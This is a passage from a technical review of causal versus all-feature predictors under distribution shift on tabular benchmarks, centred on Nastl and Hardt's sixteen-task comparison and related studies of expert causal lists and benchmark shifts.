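Results about missing arrows transfer better between tasks, because missing arrows remove useful information in all of them. But the size of the loss depends on how much the remaining variables can compensate, so we can't use the damage from removing 50 per cent of the arrows in a gene network to work out how many missing parents a hospital model can tolerate.

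### What discovery algorithms return on real data

Nastl and Hardt ran three discovery algorithms on their benchmark tasks: invariant causal prediction (the cautious method described earlier), the PC algorithm, and fast causal inference (FCI). PC starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the connection between any two that a statistical test finds independent given others, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. FCI is related but also allows for unmeasured common causes.

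The algorithms rarely found any parents of the target. Invariant causal prediction did so in 1 of 6 tasks, PC in 4 of 14 and FCI in 1 of 14. In the other tasks, an analyst who followed the algorithm would have had no features for a parent-only predictor. In the linear model with eight parents and one symptom, losing every parent raises the break-even shift from 1.41 to 3.16.

PC can return an empty result even when it finds that a feature is connected to the target, because it can't always determine which one is the cause. That is closer to the "unknown" entries of Reuter and colleagues than to a claim that the feature isn't a parent, but the parent-only predictor leaves the feature out either way.

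When the algorithms did return parents, they returned very few, and not all of them were plausible. For unemployment, PC returned occupation and weeks worked in the past year. Nastl and Hardt accept occupation as a cause but regard weeks worked as a result of unemployment. This false parent is dangerous because it is presumably a strong predictor and would get a large weight. The output also omits most of the eleven features that Nastl and Hardt consider clear causes.

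Models built on the returned parents predicted about as well as models built on the clear causes in three of the six cases where a method succeeded: the only one for invariant causal prediction, the only one for FCI, and one of PC's four. But in all six cases, a broader set of possible causes chosen by the researchers gave a better combination of accuracy in familiar and new domains.

These results describe only how often the algorithms found something. We can't tell how often they were right, because counting missing and false parents requires knowing the true parents, and the only reference for these tasks is expert judgement. Nastl and Hardt did not test graphs proposed by language models, so their results give no error rate for those either.

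### How far apart can expert graphs be?

The experts' own uncertainty gives a rough indication of how many errors to expect. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and they drew up two lists for each task. The strict list contains only the clearly causal features, and the broad list adds the arguably causal ones. The counts for six of the tasks are:

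| Task | Strict list | Broad list | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Hypertension | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Income | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Food stamps | 12 | 25 | 28 |
| Voting | 8 | 36 | 54 |

For diabetes, the broad list has 17 features, 13 of which are not on the strict list. Those 13 are parents that the strict list misses if the broad list is exactly right, or false parents if the strict list is. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and Nastl and Hardt say they likely made some mistakes. Across all sixteen tasks, the strict list omits a median of about 70 per cent of the broad list.

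This measures how much two standards of evidence disagree, not an error rate. It suggests that real parent sets can contain far more errors than the one or two wrong arrows in many worked examples. In the linear model with eight equal parents and one symptom, a graph that misses six of the parents (75 per cent) has a break-even shift of 2.83, twice that of the correct graph. The loss would be smaller if the doubtful features had weak effects or were closely correlated with the certain ones.

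Nastl and Hardt also tested the effect of misclassifying a single feature. They removed each feature from the strict list in turn, and in every task but one, the resulting models did no better in new domains than a model using all features. Adding one more feature to the broad list left accuracy in new domains about the same or improved it. For most tasks, they tried 500 random sets of features, and almost none clearly outperformed the full set.

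The exception was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The model was more accurate in new domains without data on which skill the question tested, although the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. The same skill may affect answers differently in different domains. If so, the target's own mechanism has changed, and the guarantee for causal features doesn't apply.

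These checks help answer the objection that one mislabelled feature explains the results, but they are less informative about larger errors. If the strict diabetes list lacks ten true parents, removing one more or restoring one will not show how a correct list would perform.

### From error rates to tolerance

A tolerance counts errors in one particular graph, but an analyst is more likely to know roughly how often a method goes wrong. The earlier results can be converted. Take the linear model with eight equal parents and four symptoms that all shift together. Suppose that the graph misses each parent with one fixed probability and lists each symptom as a parent with another, all independently. The chance that the parent-only predictor does no worse than the all-feature predictor is then:

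| Parents missed | δ = 1.5, 10% of symptoms listed | δ = 1.5, 30% listed | δ = 2, 10% listed | δ = 2, 30% listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 89% | over 99% | 97% |
| 30% | 61% | 54% | 98% | 82% |
| 50% | 20% | 19% | 94% | 68% |
| 70% | 2% | 3% | 84% | 54% |

At the moderate shift, the result depends almost entirely on how many parents are missing. A method that misses 30 per cent of them gives the parent-only predictor little better than an even chance of beating the all-features model, however well the method excludes symptoms. If strict expert lists miss about 70 per cent of the parents, the parent-only predictor almost always loses.

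At the stronger shift, missing parents matter less and false symptoms more. With half the parents missing, raising the share of falsely listed symptoms from 10 to 30 per cent lowers the chance of success from 94 to 68 per cent. The all-feature predictor does little better than predicting the average at this shift, so the high percentages in the bottom row are less impressive than they look.

Errors in real graphs are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who mistakes one symptom for a cause may well make the same mistake with similar symptoms, and an algorithm with too little data will tend to miss many weak parents at once. At the same average error rate, clustered mistakes produce more nearly correct graphs and more very wrong ones than independent mistakes do. Even an accurate average rate would therefore not be enough to tell whether a particular graph is within the predictor's tolerance.

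## What happened on sixteen tabular prediction tasks?

Nobody can directly measure tolerance for graph error on real data without knowing the true graph. The closest substitute is Nastl and Hardt's comparison, on sixteen prediction tasks, of models using expert-chosen causes with models using all available features. They also altered the lists of causes to test whether mistakes in those lists could explain the result.

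### The tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of fifteen yes-or-no prediction tasks that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) present in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. The other two predict health-care use and household poverty from US survey data. Each task has a training domain and a test domain.

Gardner and colleagues included a dataset only if ordinary models, tuned and given every feature, had significantly different accuracy in the test domain than in the training domain. So something that affects all-feature models changes between domains in these tasks, though not necessarily the link between the target and its effects. The table shows seven of the tasks. Its last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy are lost between domains by a tuned tree model with all features and by a majority prediction, which always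 gives the answer that is more common in the training domain.

| Task | Training domain | Test domain | Tree model | Majority prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other respondents | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Over 47 hours | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Public health coverage | No disability | Disability | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Income | Eight US regions | New England | 1.3 | 7.7 |
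| Voting | Rest of the US | The South | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Hospital mortality | Other insurance | Medicare | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | About 700 schools | Ten other schools | 34.5 | 13.2 |

The majority prediction uses no features, so its accuracy changes only when the outcome becomes more or less common. For diabetes, sepsis and public coverage, the tree model loses about as much accuracy as the majority prediction, so much of its loss may reflect a change in how common the outcome is. For income and voting, the features compensate for most of that change. ASSISTments is the only one of the seven tasks in which the tree model loses far more accuracy than the majority prediction.

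Gardner and colleagues trained 19 types of model on all the features of the TableShift tasks. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.81. In-domain accuracy and the change in the outcome's frequency together accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in out-of-domain accuracy. This pattern holds across models and tasks. If it also holds across feature sets, anything that improves in-domain accuracy should also improve out-of-domain accuracy, and dropping informative features should reduce both.

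### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt put a feature on the strict list of causes only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue for. The broad list adds features that plausibly affect the target, and features that affect it but may also be affected by it. A feature counts as anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

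The diabetes task has 25 features. The strict list contains four: education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Marital status is included because research links marital stress to diabetes. The broad list adds thirteen, including income, body mass index, diet, alcohol, exercise and mental health. Six features count as anti-causal: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease and health insurance. The remaining two, state and survey year, fit none of these groups.

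The 25 features don't include age, although the risk of diabetes rises with it. So even a perfect list of causal parents would lack an important cause, and blood pressure and heart disease probably act partly as proxies for age.

For other tasks, the strict lists leave out features that most people would call causes. The strict list for income consists of age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and hours worked are only on the broad list, since people need money to pay for college and those with other income may choose to work less. For hospital mortality, the strict list has 5 of 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Vital signs are only on the broad list. Nastl and Hardt accept that this caution risks excluding true parents, and it almost certainly did in these two tasks.

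The sorting also varies between tasks. State of residence counts as a cause of receiving food stamps and an arguable cause of income. It counts as neither for public health coverage, even though states help set the rules for who gets that coverage.

### Training and comparing the models

For each list and for the full set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to withstand shifts. In the eight tasks with enough separate training domains, they added methods that look for relationships that hold across all of them. They therefore used 23 methods in each of these eight tasks and 12 in each of the others. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domain, not the test domain. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

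They then compared feature sets by accuracy in both domains. Each set's Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model with the same features matched in one domain and beat in the other. One feature set dominates another if its frontier lies above the other's. This is fairer than comparing single models, since a set can't lose merely because one type of model suits it badly. For the TableShift tasks, they also added the best result reported by Gardner and colleagues. This gave the full feature set one extra candidate, which probably matters little among so many.

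### The main results

The full feature set had the highest accuracy in both domains in all sixteen tasks, and the broad list beat the strict list in all sixteen. Both results hold "up to error bars", which are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so they include ties. Nastl and Hardt show the accuracies in plots, which give these approximate ranges, in per cent, from the majority prediction to the best models:

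| Task | Training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.2–87.8 | 82.5–83.5 |
| Unemployment | 96.6–97.4 | 95–96 |
| Hospital mortality | 90–96 | 87–89 |
| Income | 68–84 | 60–80 |

In three of these four tasks, the best model is only slightly more accurate in the test domain than always predicting the majority class. If the diabetes graph includes no parents of the target, the causal predictor can only predict the majority class, which is about one percentage point less accurate than the best model. For income, the same error lowers accuracy by about twenty points. A count of sixteen wins out of sixteen gives both tasks equal weight.

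Models built on the strict list essentially predicted the majority class in seven of the sixteen tasks. A classifier predicts diabetes only for people whose estimated risk is above 50 per cent, and education, sex, smoking and marital status will rarely push anyone that high. The estimated risks may still differ sensibly between people, but accuracy doesn't measure this. Squared error on the probabilities and AUC would, so these results understate what the strict lists can do.

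Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, and reached the same conclusions. Always predicting the more common outcome scores 50 per cent on this measure. In the plots, balanced accuracy reaches only about 56 per cent for diabetes, and for childhood lead poisoning it stays within about three points of 50 for every feature set. The lead task is counted among the sixteen, but it can therefore hardly be used to distinguish a good list of causes from a bad one.

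In seven tasks, the full feature set had a significantly smaller shift gap than the strict list, meaning that it lost less accuracy between domains. The strict list had the smaller gap only for hospital mortality, where its models in effect predicted that every patient would survive. The full set and the broad list had indistinguishable gaps in fifteen tasks. The specialised causal methods, tested on eight tasks, never improved on ordinary models trained on the broad list.

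### Why effects of the target helped

Nastl and Hardt consider some features anti-causal in five tasks (income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty). On their own, these features predicted no better in the training domain than always predicting the majority class, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

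The lung example can explain the contrast. A predictor that uses only the cough score gives it a weight of 0.75 and has an error of 0.75 at the first hospital. If average smoking is higher by 3 at the second hospital, the error rises to 1.31 because the predictor treats part of the extra coughing as noise. But adding the cough score to dust and smoking still cuts the error from 1 to 0.5 at both hospitals. A shift in the causes changes the overall relationship between cough and disease, but not their relationship given the causes.

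An analyst who wrongly listed all the known effects as parents would therefore have predicted better in these five tasks, with six false parents each for diabetes and poverty, three each for income and unemployment, and two for hypertension. In the linear model, this happens when the shift in the effects is below the break-even point. These results are the study's most direct evidence about effects mistaken for parents, the kind of false parent that can do unlimited harm.

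Two things limit how far this result generalises. The effect features were added as a group, so a helpful one may have masked a harmful one. The lists of causal features also probably omitted several of the target's parents, and in the linear model, missing parents make a shifted effect feature more likely to improve prediction.

### Which other features mattered

Nastl and Hardt also removed anti-causal and other non-causal features from the full set, one at a time. In six tasks, they single out non-causal features whose removal significantly lowered out-of-domain accuracy:

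- For income, these include marital status, insurance through an employer and the survey year.
- For income and food stamps, a person's relationship to the head of the household matters.
- For voting, they include opinions on abortion, religion and gun control.
- For hypertension, the feature is the state of residence.
- For public health coverage, they are the state and the year.
- For sepsis, it is the hospital.

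They explain most of these as signs of a person's economic or social circumstances, which makes them proxies in the sense used above. But some may be misclassified causes. State rules affect who gets public health coverage, and a hospital's infection control can plausibly affect the risk of sepsis. To the extent that the full set predicts better because of such features, the lists are missing parents, and a better graph would recover some of the loss.

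Nastl and Hardt also suggest a more general reason. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the most accurate classifier in one domain is also the most accurate in the rest, and a good model with all features will come close to it. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, so that domains differ only in how common each type of person is. It can fail if the weights also depend on the target. Suppose 40 per cent of people with certain features have a disease, and the test domain has twice as many sick people for every healthy one. In that domain, 57 per cent of people with those features have the disease, so the best prediction for them changes from "no" to "yes".

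### What the misclassification tests can detect

The tests with altered lists come closest to measuring tolerance on real data. Nastl and Hardt tested 132 strict lists with one feature removed and 60 broad lists with one feature added. These changes gave no reason to doubt the main result outside ASSISTments.

Removing single features from the strict lists would show whether a list's only serious fault was one harmful false parent, and adding single features to the broad lists would show whether one important parent was missing. But nobody removed single features from the broad lists, where false parents are most likely because these lists deliberately include features that the target may affect.

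The linear model shows what such tests can miss. Suppose there are eight equal parents and one symptom that shifts by δ = 2, with the same numbers as before. The strict list includes two of the parents, and the broad list includes all eight plus the symptom.

| Features used | Error at δ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Strict list | 2.50 |
| Strict list with one parent removed | 2.75 |
| Broad list (same as all features) | 1.50 |
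| Broad list with an irrelevant feature added | 1.50 |
| Correct list (eight parents) | 1.00 |

The ranking is the one Nastl and Hardt observed. The full set predicts best, the broad list does about as well, and the strict list does worse. None of the one-feature changes they tried would alter this ranking, even though the correct graph would clearly perform best.

Their random feature sets are a better check on this possibility. They drew 500 for each of fourteen tasks, leaving out the two with 7,491 features, and trained four of the best model types on each. In the example above, 9 of the 512 possible feature sets beat the all-feature predictor, so 500 random draws would include about nine winning sets. With thirty equal parents contributing the same total variance, the expected number of winning sets in 500 draws falls below one. No random set won outside ASSISTments, which is good evidence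 against an undetected winning set in tasks with a few important causes but weak evidence in tasks with many.

How well 500 draws cover the possible feature sets also depends on the number of features. The childhood lead task has seven features, so 500 draws would cover nearly all of its 128 possible sets, but no feature set predicts much there. Income has 23 features and about 8 million possible sets. If every set is equally likely, about 97 per cent of the draws differ from any given list of parents by between 7 and 16 features. The tests therefore go from one error to errors on about half of all features, with little in between.

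That can't produce a curve of prediction error against the number of graph errors. Such a curve would require lists that are wrong by one, two, four and eight features, with many random versions of each and with missing and false parents varied separately. Even then, the starting list would be expert opinion, so the horizontal axis would show distance from that opinion rather than from the truth.

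There is also little for such a curve to measure in these tasks, because neither list had an advantage over the full set to lose. Where a list does strictly worse than the full set before anyone corrupts it, the tolerance for further errors is in practice zero for an analyst who wants to match the full set. If the correct list would also do worse, the tolerance is undefined, as it is for weak shifts in the lung example.

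### The ASSISTments exception

ASSISTments, the exception mentioned earlier, concerns students' first attempts at questions in an online learning tool. With all features, accuracy falls from over 90 per cent at the training schools to about 60 per cent at the ten test schools, little better than always predicting the majority class.

At the test schools, some of the random feature sets and one altered strict list beat the full set. All of them lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. Judging by the plots, leaving it out improved accuracy by well over ten percentage points. Nastl and Hardt note that this exception does not support causal predictors, since the skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

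They do report that the mix of skills differs strongly between the training and test schools. In theory, a shift in a cause should be harmless, but a model has to learn from data how the cause affects the target, separately for each skill. If the test schools practise skills that are rare at the training schools, the model's estimates for those skills may be poor.

The mechanism that determines the target may also have changed, for instance if schools teach a skill at different times. Nastl and Hardt give an example from education research, where smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

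The strict list for this task is doubtful because it includes the number of attempts and the number of hints, which are both at least partly effects of the outcome. A student whose first answer is wrong tries again and may then ask for hints. Hints can also be a cause, since the system marks an answer wrong if the student starts by asking for one. Both counts would be strong predictors, which may explain why accuracy at the training schools is so high.

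If that is right, the altered strict list that beat the full set was missing one parent and probably included two false ones. It won because the missing feature was the one that hurt predictions at the new schools, while the two false parents apparently remained predictive there. The number of graph errors would have been a poor guide to which smaller feature set won in this task, the only one where any did.

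### Later studies and newer models

The experiment by Reddy and colleagues described above, which used the same lists on eight tasks, is the closest to a replication. Its results clearly favor the full set over the strict list, but not over the broad one.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models do well on tabular benchmarks because most features there are causes of the target. They simulated data with 50 features and varied the proportion of causes to effects. Ordinary models still did well when effects were present, and no method was best in every setting. This experiment compares training methods, not feature sets, but it suggests that a shortage of effects among the features isn't the whole reason ordinary models do well.

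Nobody seems to have used tabular foundation models to repeat the comparison between causal features and all features. These models are neural networks pretrained on very many tables, often simulated from structural causal models. Given a new table, they take its labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the other rows without further training. Training on causal simulations might make them robust to shifts.

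Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on the TableShift tasks for loan repayment, voting and childhood lead. The models generally ranked cases less well in the test domain, losing 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC, and those that did better in the training domain tended to do better in the test domain too. Gardner and colleagues found the same pattern for older models, so one would expect the full feature set to predict best here too, but that is a guess, because the study covers only three tasks and doesn't compare feature sets. Its conclusions about pretraining data deserve less weight, because it lists TabFM as pretrained on real data but elsewhere describes that model's training data as synthetic. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tests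 one of these models on three other TableShift tasks.

In very large datasets, higher accuracy in the training domain may not bring higher accuracy in the test domain. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight real tasks with between 10,000 and about ten million rows. When they tuned neural networks on data from the training domain, adding rows beyond roughly a million improved accuracy in that domain but reduced it in the test domain on several tasks. Tuning on data that resembled the test domain generally prevented this.

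Nastl and Hardt tuned on the training domain, and several of their tasks have more than a million rows, so some of their models may have done worse out of domain than they could have. It isn't clear which feature set this would hurt more. Rubachev and colleagues kept the features fixed, so their results don't answer that question.

*CAFE* (2026), by contrast, reports a result in favour of using causal information. Its method constructs new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal graph. On the kind of US census data used in four of the sixteen tasks, the method kept 91 to 95 per cent of its original performance when the state or year changed. In two of three shifts, a method that constructs features by correlation did worse than using the raw features.

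The graph in *CAFE* only influences which features the method builds and doesn't limit the model to the target's parents. A faulty graph should do less damage when used this way, as it did when Kyono and van der Schaar used one to choose among trained models. The percentages also have the same weakness as the shift gap, since one model can keep more of its performance than another and still predict worse.

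## Do the benchmarks contain shifts that favour causal features?

Using all features gave the best predictions on all sixteen tasks, and there are three likely explanations. The shifts may have been too weak to reach the break-even point, in which case a causal graph could still improve predictions at a more unusual hospital. The lists of causes may have been wrong, in which case analysts need better graphs. Or the data may lack important causes, so that no list could have been right and analysts need better data.

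In the lung example, the all-feature predictor wins in all three cases, but the errors change in different ways between the two hospitals:

| Explanation | Change at the second hospital | Parent-only error | All-feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shift | Cough scores higher by 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.75 |
| Smoking missing from the list | Average smoking higher by 1 | 2 → 3 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Smoking never measured | Average smoking higher by 1 | 2 → 3 | 0.67 → 0.78 |

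If the list is correct and the shift is weak, the parent-only error stays the same. If smoking is missing from the list, the error rises, and an analyst can fix the list only if someone measured smoking.

In seven of the sixteen tasks, models using the strict list lost significantly more accuracy between domains than models using all features. This counts against weak shifts as the only explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because even a correct classifier that uses only causal parents can lose accuracy if the new domain has more people whose risk is close to 50 per cent.

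### Do the listed causes have unstable effects?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) attribute the causal features' poor results to the lists of causal features or to the data. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the tasks where the causal lists did worst compared with the full set. For these tasks, Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were on the causal lists, including place of birth and race for income, and age, personal income, and difficulties with vision and memory for public coverage. For many non-causal features, the relation changed little or not at all.

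Machlanski and colleagues reason that a true cause should keep its relation to the target, so the plots suggest that the labels are wrong or that there are unmeasured confounders. They add that the all-feature models' success is unsurprising if the non-causal features were stable.

Whether this follows depends on what the plots measure, which is the Fréchet dataset distance. Gardner and colleagues proposed this distance as an approximate measure of how much the target's distribution given the features changes between two domains. It compares a reference classifier's internal representations of the domains. Nastl and Hardt computed it separately for each feature, after choosing their lists and running their experiments.

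They probably measured each feature alone. For income, the distance for all features together is 1.40, but the axis for single features runs to 20. For hypertension, the distance is 0.04 and the axis runs to 60,000. Such a large discrepancy also casts doubt on whether the measure has a stable scale.

A feature's relation to the target can change when one looks at that feature alone, even if the relation given all the parents does not. Suppose that average smoking at the second hospital is higher by 6 and that its questionnaire adds 2 to every cough score. The best predictions of severity from different sets of features are then:

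| Features | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | D | D + 6 |
| Cough | 0.75C | 0.75C |
| Dust and smoking | D + S | D + S |
| Dust, smoking and cough | 0.5(D + S) + 0.5C | 0.5(D + S) + 0.5C − 1 |

Dust's relation to the disease, considered without the other features, changes a great deal even though dust is a true cause. The cough is a symptom whose mechanism has changed, but its relation to the disease stays the same because the numbers are chosen so that the effects of the extra smoking and the new questionnaire cancel exactly. A plot of single features would therefore look like the ones that Machlanski and colleagues criticise, even though every label is correct and every relevant cause is measured. The parent-only predictor still has the lower error, 1 against 1.5.

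The plots can't show that the labels are wrong or that causes are missing, because a shift in another measured cause can produce the same pattern. A better check would compare the target's relation to all the listed causes together between the two domains.

In public coverage, the training domain contains people without a disability and the test domain contains people with one. The questions about vision and memory are disability questions, so everyone in the training domain should answer no to both, and no model can learn from the training data what a yes means. A large change in these two features is almost inevitable, whether or not they are causes.

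Machlanski and colleagues may still be right about the lists, which almost certainly omit some parents. They also mention that noisy measurement can make a true cause a poor predictor. They disagree with Nastl and Hardt less than it first appears, because Nastl and Hardt accept the causal theory and conclude that real tabular data rarely meet its assumptions. Nastl and Hardt cite the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people suppose.

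### A simulation in which the causal feature wins

To show when causal features help, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the causal feature, **r** contains the features labelled non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. Two linear regressions were trained on data with s = 1, one using only x and the other using all the features. The all-feature model did better on test data with s = 1, and the model using only x did better when s was −1.

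If x and **r** are uncorrelated, the one-half rule predicts both results, because s is above one half in the first case and below it in the second. The simulation tested only no change and complete reversal, so it doesn't show how strong a shift has to be to favour causal features.

The equation also doesn't describe the situation it is meant to illustrate. **r** appears in the target's own equation, so the usual reading is that it is a set of direct causes whose effects reverse. On that reading, the model using only x omits some of the target's parents, and it predicts better because the target's mechanism has changed, which the theory assumes won't happen.

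The arithmetic can still hold, because if **r** is normally distributed, the same data could come from a graph in which x and y cause **r** and their effect on **r** reverses. The simulation therefore fairly demonstrates that a reversed association favours dropping the feature, but it isn't evidence about the sixteen tasks, where nobody has shown such a reversal.

### Benchmarks that never break the spurious correlation

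*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) examines which benchmarks could reveal an advantage for causal models. It shows that a benchmark is a reliable test if, in the test domain, the non-causal features' correlations with the label are reversed or their signal-to-noise ratio is sufficiently reduced.

Both parts of this condition have counterparts in the linear model. A reversal means a negative s, well below the break-even point of ½. For the cough, a sufficient reduction in the signal-to-noise ratio means at least tripling the noise variance. With squared error, a constant shift in the cough scores can also favour the parent-only predictor without either change.

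Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They treat "accuracy on the line", the common pattern in which models that do better in the training domain also do better in the test domain, as a warning sign that a benchmark may lack such a shift. If spurious features did real harm in the test domain, the models that relied on them most would gain accuracy in the training domain and lose it in the test domain, and the pattern would disappear.

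Their audit found the pattern in most leading benchmarks, so they consider most of them unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The audit covered image datasets, not the sixteen tabular tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, but Gardner and colleagues found the same pattern on the TableShift tasks. By the audit's standard, those tasks as a group probably contain few shifts that would favour a parent-only predictor.

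The warning sign can mislead in both directions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line can arise from pooling different kinds of test cases. They search the test data for coherent subsets in which the pattern fails. In the lung example, suppose 40 per cent of the second hospital's patients fill in a questionnaire that adds 2 to their cough scores. The all-feature predictor's average error across all the hospital's patients is 0.9, lower than the parent-only predictor's, but its error among those 40 per cent is 1.5.

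Some of the subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* contain more than half of the test data. This is good evidence that a model can do better overall while doing worse on many cases. It is weaker evidence about which model to deploy, because finding the subsets requires knowing how models performed on the test cases.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The absence of this pattern therefore doesn't prove that a spurious correlation has reversed.

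If a well-specified benchmark includes only datasets in which spurious correlations break, models that rely on those correlations will lose accuracy on it. Such a benchmark is useful for testing whether a method avoids spurious features, but estimating how often users will meet these shifts requires a sample of shifts chosen for some other reason.

A study of medical data suggests that shifts may have to be extreme to favour causal features. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to the data and compared standard training with methods designed to withstand shifts. These methods did significantly better only when the added correlation was extremely strong. Standard models then relied on it completely and did worse than chance in a test domain where it was flipped.

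Even then, the special methods did much worse than a standard model trained without the added correlation. This gap shows how much someone with a good causal graph can gain by knowing which feature to ignore. The experiment supports weak shifts as an explanation for the sixteen tasks, but it can't rule out wrong lists or missing causes, because the researchers knew exactly which correlation was spurious.

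### How often does the target's relation to the features change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured this on tabular data for a testbed they call WhyShift. They separate two reasons a model may do worse in a new place. The mix of people may differ, or people with the same features may have different outcomes. To tell these apart, they focus on kinds of people who are common in both places. If their outcomes differ between the places, the relationship between the features and the target has changed.

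They found 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In their introduction, they attribute 80 per cent of these falls mainly to a changed relation, but later they report that a changed relation accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2 per cent of the pairs. They don't reconcile the two figures, but under either one, the changed relation was the main cause of the loss in most pairs.

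Seven examples show how much the shifts vary. The last column gives R², which measures how closely test accuracy follows training-domain accuracy across models, with 1 meaning a perfect straight line:

| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
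| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the income shift between age groups artificially, by resampling. In the five shifts where a changed relation causes most of the loss, accuracy on the line is weak or absent. So tabular data do contain the kind of shift that Salaudeen and colleagues find missing from most benchmarks, at least judging by accuracy on the line.

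These shifts don't necessarily favour the parent-only predictor, though. Liu and colleagues measured the target's relation to all the features, and that relation can change for several reasons. If a symptom's mechanism changes, the target's relation to its parents stays the same, and the parent-only predictor may predict better than the model using all features. If an unmeasured cause shifts or the target's own mechanism changes, the parent-only predictor gets worse too.

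Liu and colleagues suspect that the shifts come from missing features, such as unrecorded economic and political conditions. In their income example, which fits this explanation, they found large differences between California and Puerto Rico among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Education and occupation are plausible causes of income, so a predictor that used only causes would probably fail for these people as well. WhyShift is good evidence that shifts in tabular data aren't generally weak, but it can't show whether they come from a changed symptom or a missing cause.

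The usual ways of splitting data also seem to give weak shifts. When Liu and colleagues split five popular datasets by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group. One of these datasets comes from the same health survey as Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task. They split that task's data by race, so a weak shift is a plausible explanation for their result on that task in particular.

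### The case for using all features

Nastl and Hardt argue that those who recommend causal methods bear the burden of proof and should produce real datasets on which these methods perform better. This seems a fair response to the claim that causal features generally predict better in new domains, because an untested possibility of stronger shifts does not justify a certain loss on familiar data. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge promising results for causal methods on images, including photographs of wild animals.

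Their theoretical argument is that the same classifier is optimal in every domain if the domains are reweightings of one another. This holds when only the mix of people changes. In that case, a well-trained all-feature model can't predict worse than a parent-only one, however strong the shift. But in WhyShift, a change in the mix was seldom the main reason for a large loss of accuracy.

For yes-or-no predictions, the argument holds somewhat more widely, because the best answer for a person changes only if their risk crosses 50 per cent. If everyone's odds of the outcome double, for example, the best answer changes only for people whose original risk was between 33 and 50 per cent. There may be few such people when the outcome is rare.

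This helps explain why all-feature classifiers can do well even if the relation changes. It also means that accuracy is not a sensitive test for such a change.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases in which causal models might help. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues used data from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could identify low-risk patients to treat safely at home. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues warned that a model could mistakenly recommend home treatment for pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model could therefore treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

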